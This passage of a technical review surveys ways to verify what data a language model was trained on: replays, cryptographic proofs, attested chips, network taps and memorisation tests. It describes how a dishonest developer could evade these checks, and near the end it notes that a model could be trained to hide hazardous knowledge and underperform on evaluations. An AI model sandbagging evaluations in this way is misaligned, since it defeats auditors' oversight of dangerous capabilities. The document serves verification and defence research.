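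The program has to hash the same copy of the data that it trains on, so it must contain the whole training step, including the part that combines gradients from thousands of chips.

Hashing the batches themselves is probably fast enough. At 10 GB per second, the network card mentioned earlier could hash a 67 MB batch from the running example in about 7 milliseconds. Hashing all traffic between chips is much harder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that NVIDIA's current confidential-computing feature lacks both the interface and the speed to continuously hash traffic between GPUs inside a machine. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install.

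The auditor also has to trust the chip manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. Cloud customers use attestation to protect their data from whoever runs the machines. Here the trainer may own the machines, have them to itself for months and have a strong reason to extract the signing key. One extracted key could let the trainer sign false records for steps that no chip ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that a few companies control these designs and that members of an international agreement may not trust those companies' supply chains.

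Attestation is still a promising replacement for Liu and Sharma's obfuscated program. That program must run somewhere the trainer can't tamper with, and a protected part of a chip is a better place than the trainer's own Python process. The replays would then serve as a check on the chip, since an attested record that didn't match a rerun would show that something had gone wrong.

### Proofs about the finished model

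Since proving the training process is so expensive, some researchers prove facts about the result instead. The method of Tan and colleagues works for simple models whose training has a single best answer for any given dataset. The error of such a model is shaped like a bowl, with the best weights w\* at the bottom. The slope is zero there and grows with distance, so the slope at any other point shows how far away the bottom can be. If L is the error on the committed dataset and λ is the strength of regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, then:

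*distance from w to w\* ≤ (length of the gradient of L at w) / λ*

If λ = 0.25 and the gradient has length 0.0025, the model is within 0.01 of the best one. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that it computed the gradient correctly on the committed data. It doesn't prove how it found the weights, so the proof's size doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For logistic regression on datasets of 30,000 to about a million records, the proofs took between 0.22 and 4.89 hours.

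For these models, the result is stronger than a proof of fit. Since the committed data alone determines w\*, no other data can have had much influence on a model very close to w\*, even if the trainer used some. In tests with a distance of 0.01, none of 1,000 nearby models changed any confident prediction.

That advantage disappears for language models. Their error surface has many low points instead of one, so a model that fits the committed corpus well could also have learned a great deal from other text. Developers also stop training long before the gradient reaches zero. And calculating the gradient over the whole corpus would take about as much computation as the training run, because the model reads each sequence only once.

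*zkLLMPoT* proves a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proving the loss on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for each part of the computation, and the proof uses weights rounded to integers.

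The training corpus is not part of the proof, but an auditor could draw the test sequences from it by asking the trainer to open random leaves under the corpus root. A low loss on these sequences would show that the model fits the committed data. This is weak evidence that the model was trained on that data, since a good model also predicts similar text it was not trained on.

The auditor could also measure the model's loss on excluded documents. A surprisingly low loss on one would suggest that the model had memorised it. Further training on a subject also lowers the loss on other texts about that subject. *zkLLMPoT* cites an earlier experiment in which training on biomedical papers reduced the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A similar drop on hazardous biology in a filtered model would deserve investigation, but to recognise it the auditor would need to know what loss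 to expect from a clean model of the same quality.

A high loss on an excluded document would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have learned the same facts from a paraphrase, or the trainer might have fine-tuned it to assign low probabilities to the original wording. Neither a low loss on the corpus nor a high loss on excluded documents shows that the model saw nothing else. These proofs are best used alongside replays, to look for signs of training that the replays may have missed.

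### Assumptions, scale and cost

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Largest demonstration | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of random steps, Liu and Sharma | The attesting program on the trainer's machines | 2 billion parameters on two GPUs | Up to 1.19 times the training time, with 1% of steps replayed |
| Proofs of sampled steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The proof system, the network taps and exact reruns | Determinism only, with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs | Estimated 2–10% of training cost, including a small sample of proofs; about $14,000 per fully proved step |
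| Proof of every step, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | The proof system | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step |
| Proof of a fine-tuning step, VeriLoRA | The proof system | 13 billion parameters, low-rank training only | About 250 seconds per step |
| Attested chips | The manufacturer and the chip's physical security | No test at frontier scale | Six to ten years to develop purpose-built chips |
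| Closeness to the best model, Tan and colleagues | The proof system | Logistic regression on about a million records | 0.22 to 4.89 hours per model |
| Loss on chosen texts, *zkLLMPoT* | The proof system and the auditor's choice of texts | 13 billion parameters, from separate benchmarks | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

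## Checking for training outside the record: starting weights, undeclared steps and later stages

If the trainer hashes the weights and optimiser state before and after every declared step, and the auditor has replayed or seen proofs of enough steps to trust the rest, the auditor knows what happened in those steps. The auditor still doesn't know whether the model had any other training.

### Starting weights

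Training from scratch starts from random weights. A dishonest trainer could instead start from a model already trained on excluded documents, and every later check would pass. Choi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the trainer starts from the finished weights and reports a run with no steps.

The trainer should compute the starting weights with a published generator, from the same seed that fixes the batch order. The auditor then runs the generator too and compares the hash of the result with the first hash in the chain, which should take minutes for 70 billion weights. Checking that the starting weights look random isn't enough. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer can pick a "random" start close to the weights it wants, and that statistical tests are too loose to stop this. The generator has to compute each weight from the seed and the weight's position in the model,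 because otherwise the result could depend on how many machines the trainer used.

The starting optimiser state needs the same check, which is simple for Adam because its running averages start at zero. Liu and Sharma put a single hash of the starting weights and optimiser state in the first record of their chain, and their verifier holds a full copy of both.

Some developers have good reasons to start from an existing model. That model then needs its own record, going back to random starting weights, because the new model inherits what the old one learned. Akgül and colleagues' scheme proves fine-tuning from a committed base model, so it can't rule out that the base model was trained on the excluded documents.

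### Undeclared steps between declared ones

To rule out extra steps in the middle of a run, the auditor checks that the weights and optimiser state at the end of each step have the same hashes as those at the start of the next. If the trainer secretly trains on other text between steps 500,000 and 500,001, the hashes won't match.

The trainer could avoid the mismatch by folding the hidden training into a declared step and recording the whole change as the result of a permitted batch. A replay or proof of that step would then fail. Chaining the steps therefore moves the hidden training into a step that sampling could pick, since sampling only covers declared steps.

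In the running example, the weights and Adam's averages come to about 420 GB at two bytes per number, or roughly 100 MB on each of the 4,096 GPUs. Each GPU's share takes about 10 milliseconds to hash at 10 GB per second, plus the time to copy it off the chip. Liu and Sharma save time by hashing only their sketch of the weights, which can miss some changes between steps. Their security proof therefore assumes that the attesting program makes each step start from the same block of memory in which the last one ended.

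A trainer using cryptographic proofs can build the chain into the proofs themselves. In the scheme of Akgül and colleagues, each step's proof includes the hashes of the state before and after that step. The trainer merges these proofs into one for each pass over the data, then merges those into a single proof for the whole run, from which the auditor reads the final hash.

For older runs, the auditor may have only saved checkpoints. Choi and colleagues tested whether these could reveal a switch between runs by taking the record of one GPT-2 run and continuing it after the ninth checkpoint with checkpoints from another. The weights jumped at the join, and the model after it showed signs of having memorised recent data but not the data from before the join. A trainer could disguise the jump by inserting invented checkpoints that move gradually from one run to the other, and could also make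 the error on held-out text look normal. The invented checkpoints still failed the memorisation test, because no model had trained on the data they were supposed to reflect.

### Undeclared runs

If the chain starts from random weights, has no gaps and ends at the released model, a separate secret run can influence that model only through the data it was trained on, for example if a model from the secret run generated some of that data. So an auditor checking a claim about one model mostly doesn't need to look for other runs. The auditor does need to look for them if the claim is that no model at the company trained on the excluded documents, or if the company might give some customers a different model from the one it showed the auditor.

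*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design for finding undeclared runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every saved copy to a record of a declared training run. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

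This would require observing the memory of the sampled chips and the location of nearly every chip. Shavit acknowledges that developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The design also doesn't cover small training runs or fine-tuning, which is a serious limitation here. If the running example took 90 days, training on 300 million tokens would take less than three minutes. An occasional snapshot would probably miss that training, but it could still catch the altered weights if the chips held them for longer.

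Network monitoring avoids the need for new chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for rival countries that don't trust each other's hardware. Network taps copy and hash the traffic into and out of groups of AI servers, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to enter the original data into a sealed computing environment, which recomputes the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded traffic.

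Monitoring a cluster that only runs finished models requires taps on the links that carry prompts and answers. For training, the monitored area has to be much larger, perhaps the whole cluster, or the taps have to capture the gradients and checkpoints that move between machines. Cankaya expects that there would be so much traffic that it would have to be sampled.

Taps can't detect hidden work that stays inside a machine, so the draft adds two checks. The verifier can fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen parts of it, which shows there is no room for a hidden model. It can also compare the computing power in use with the declared output. Both ideas need more testing, and the system relies on guards and inspections to keep anyone from bypassing the taps.

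Cankaya thinks secret communication channels can realistically be held below kilobits per second, but not eliminated. At one kilobit per second, bringing in 300 million uncompressed tokens would take about 111 days. That delay would be a useful barrier if the excluded documents were outside the monitored area, but a developer that filters its own data probably has them in storage nearby, so the taps would have to cover that storage too.

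Random checks are less reassuring for this purpose. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks with no failures give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the work was false. In the running example, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, fifty times the 300 million used to test the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Lowering the limit to 300 million tokens would take about 150,000 checks.

A third approach is to show that a data centre isn't training at all. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines compartmentalization, a property that running a finished model naturally has and frontier training can't have. The verifier needs evidence of how the workload divides into independent pieces. A chatbot's answer depends on fixed weights and a fairly short prompt, so anyone with the weights could recompute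 it separately. A training step in the running example depends on 420 GB of weights and averages that all the earlier steps produced.

The paper argues that a data centre couldn't pass its tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade them. A developer could use the tests to show that the data centres that only serve customers aren't doing such training, leaving the auditor to check the records of those that train. However, the argument is about frontier-scale training, so the tests might miss a short fine-tuning job on excluded documents.

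### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A record that covers only pretraining can leave out the larger part of a model's development. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and the main reinforcement learning stage took about four weeks on roughly 10,500. The later stage therefore used more than twice as many GPU-days, although most of its GPUs were generating text rather than updating weights.

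Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset needs no new methods. The trainer filters the dataset, publishes its root before the stage begins, and continues the chain from the last pretraining step. Safety training often includes dangerous requests so that the model learns to refuse them, and a hazard filter might remove these. The trainer should list any exceptions to the filter openly in a separate tree, because otherwise the claim that the model trained only on filtered text would be false.

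In reinforcement learning, the trainer can't publish a root in advance, but it can show where the text came from. A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task, including everything it writes along the way. The trainer records a hash of the task, the weights that produced the attempt, the random seed and the resulting text. The auditor picks some rollouts, runs the model again with those weights and compares the text.

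To repeat a calculation exactly, the auditor needs to know the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the trainer divided the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya notes that only the last changes while a model is running, so recording it adds very little data. If the trainer doesn't record all this, the auditor has to accept small differences in the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tests recomputation for both training and generated answers, and finds that the numerical errors are small but grow with the length of the calculation between checks.

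Beam's reinforcement learning stage generated more than 100 million rollouts. By Cankaya's arithmetic, checking 3,000 of them would show with 95% confidence that no more than about 100,000 were false. Even a true rollout can contain text that the model didn't write, such as an excluded document it found by searching the web during training. The trainer should record all text from tools and run the hazard filter on it before using the rollout for an update.

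The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes changing the layout of the training machines about five times within the same run without losing the training state. The hashes should therefore cover the weights in a fixed order that doesn't depend on which machine holds them, or the chain would appear to break at every change.

### Text written by another model

Developers often train on synthetic text, which is text that another model wrote. If that model trained on the excluded documents, it can reproduce their content in different words. The synthetic text might then pass the filter and enter the retained corpus. Every membership proof would succeed, and no check on the new model's chain would find a problem, because the new model did train only on the committed corpus.

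If a model trained on the excluded documents wrote some of the synthetic text in the corpus, the statement that the new model never trained on those documents would still be true, but much less reassuring. The trainer should label each synthetic document with a hash of the model that wrote it, so that the auditor can check whether that model has its own training record. If it doesn't, the auditor should assume that it was trained on unfiltered web text, as most language models are. The trainer could generate its synthetic text using a model with a record showing that it trained only on filtered text, or filter text from other models more strictly.

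Some developers train one model to match another's predictions for each next token, a method called distillation. A batch record that lists only tokens would omit these predictions, which contain more information than the tokens. Liu and Sharma's compiled training step takes no outside inputs, so a trainer using their system would have to include the predictions in the recorded batch.

### Matching the released weights

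Even a complete chain is evidence only about the model at its end. A trainer could copy a checkpoint, train the copy on excluded text and release that instead. Auditors can catch this by hashing the released weights and comparing the result with the last hash in the chain. Liu and Sharma's verifier recomputes the sketch from the released weights, looks for it in the record, then checks the full hash and some individual weights.

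Developers often change a model after training by rounding the weights to save memory, averaging several checkpoints or merging a fine-tuned add-on into the main weights. Each of these operations changes the weights' hash, so the trainer should record it as a further step. An auditor can easily repeat the step because it involves no training.

If the developer keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model, the auditor can't hash them, but the developer can prove that an answer came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues describe systems that do this for a single pass through a model and newer ones that cover a whole answer. Cankaya reports that proving one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one GPU. That is too slow for every customer's request but practical for a random sample. The auditor should send its requests through ordinary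 customer accounts, so that the developer can't use the clean model only for the auditor.

### Why the memorisation test misses added data

An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows why it is difficult to replace all these checks with tests of the model itself. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. In a single segment (the first, the tenth or the last), they secretly added either 50% more web text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of code from GitHub. They then ran their memorisation test on 1% of the declared data.

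The test showed no difference, even with the 50% addition. To detect the additions this way, the auditor would have had to test the model on the added text, but didn't know what that text was.

The added data did cause unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints in the affected segments, and retraining a suspicious segment could confirm that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues warn that this wouldn't catch a modest amount of data added to a few segments. A trainer might also hide the larger changes by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

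A segment of 1,000 steps in the running example contains 16.8 billion tokens. Adding 300 million tokens would increase that total by less than 2%, well below the smallest addition in the experiment.

### Testing on the excluded documents

A hazard filter may make the auditor's job easier, because the added text is no longer unknown. The developer had the excluded documents when it ran the filter, and if it kept them, it could let an auditor test the model on them in a secure facility. This is an extrapolation from the results of Choi and colleagues, who didn't try it.

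The auditor would measure the model's error on excluded documents at successive checkpoints and look for sudden improvements. They would need to test every checkpoint because this kind of memorisation fades. They should compare the results with the model's error on permitted documents about similar subjects, since a model that improves at biology in general will also improve on hazardous biology.

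A trainer who used only some of the excluded documents would be harder to catch. If the trainer used 10% of them, and the model improved more on each of those than on the median comparison text, about 55% of the excluded documents would beat the median, instead of the 50% expected if none had been used. The auditor would need to test about 1,600 excluded documents to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

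A real trainer would probably use far less than 10%. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the documents. If the running example's filter removed the same share of the text, the excluded documents would contain about 1.4 trillion tokens, and 300 million tokens would be about one part in 4,600 of that. Random testing would almost certainly miss such a small share. Testing all the excluded documents at one checkpoint would take about 3% of the training computation, assuming, as Choi and colleagues do, that measuring the error on a text takes a third as much computation as training on it. It would be better to start with the most dangerous documents, because a dishonest trainer would be most likely to want them.

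A negative result also can't rule out rewritten documents or hazardous text that was never in the original corpus.

### How far to trust membership inference

Membership inference methods try to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. Liu and Sharma note that these methods can usually provide evidence that a model used some data, but not that it didn't. The more promising recent methods look for patterns across many texts instead of judging each separately.

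The palimpsestic tests mentioned earlier rely on the order of training, because traces of earlier data fade as a model learns from later data. If the traces in the released model matched the order in the batch record, that would be good evidence that the model came from the recorded run or something close to it. But a model that also trained on a little extra text would show the same pattern, so these tests, like the memorisation test, would miss the extra text. The rank-correlation test described earlier checks directly for the absence of data from training, but it might not detect 300 million tokens in a run of 15 trillion.

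An auditor should therefore investigate a positive result and take only weak reassurance from a negative one. A positive result on the excluded documents would justify replaying every step in the part of the run where the improvement appeared.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

A hazardous-knowledge evaluation tests whether the model can answer difficult questions on topics such as making pathogens more dangerous. It can reveal knowledge from any source, including paraphrases, synthetic text and undeclared runs. It also comes closest to testing what the developer's filtering was meant to achieve.

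Choi and colleagues caution, however, that a model's capabilities can be hidden, and a dishonest trainer could teach it to answer these questions badly. An evaluator could look for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a small amount of hazardous text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, whereas a model trained to hide its knowledge would probably recover it much sooner. Shavit includes fine-tuning tests among those a government could require.

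This needs access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning under supervision. For simple questions, the developer can instead keep the weights secret and prove the answers. *zkLLMPoT* proves a model's loss on given texts, but the texts are part of the public statement, so anyone who checks the proof must see them. An auditor using hazardous texts would have to keep both the texts and the proof confidential.

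ZkAudit, the protocol that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested on small models, is more flexible. Allen and colleagues explain that the developer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data, and that auditors can then request a proof of any calculation on those weights and data. That could include the model's score on a set of questions.

A good score doesn't prove that the model trained on excluded documents, because it might have worked out the answers from ordinary biology texts. The auditor needs to compare the score with those of models of similar ability, ideally one that trained on filtered data and one that didn't. If the score is closer to that of the unfiltered model, the auditor should look first at the synthetic text and the later training stages, where the record is likely to be weakest.
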